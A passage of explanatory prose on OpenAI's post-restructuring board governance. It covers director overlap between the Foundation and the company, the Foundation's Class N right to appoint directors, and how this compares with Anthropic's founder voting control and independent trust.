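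As a modest remedy, the restructuring agreements called for one of the directors serving on the nonprofit's board in October 2025, besides Kolter, to serve only on that board within a year. Christiano is a second Foundation director with no seat on the company's board, but he was on neither board in October 2025. If OpenAI also had one of the longer-serving directors serve only on the Foundation's board, just seven non-employees would remain on the company's board, and five of them could dismiss the chief executive.

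Anthropic has divided these powers differently. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how the company's founders keep 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, while an independent trust can appoint a majority of the directors. OpenAI's Foundation appoints all of its company's directors, so on paper it has more power over the board than Anthropic's trust does.

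The Foundation may not always keep its sole right to appoint the company's directors. OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the Class N rights will survive. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, only the Foundation's board can decide to give up those rights, and it must give 21 days' notice before consenting to a change that would end the sole right to appoint directors. Without that right, if three directors were determined to keep the chief executive, the Foundation could no longer choose their replacements.
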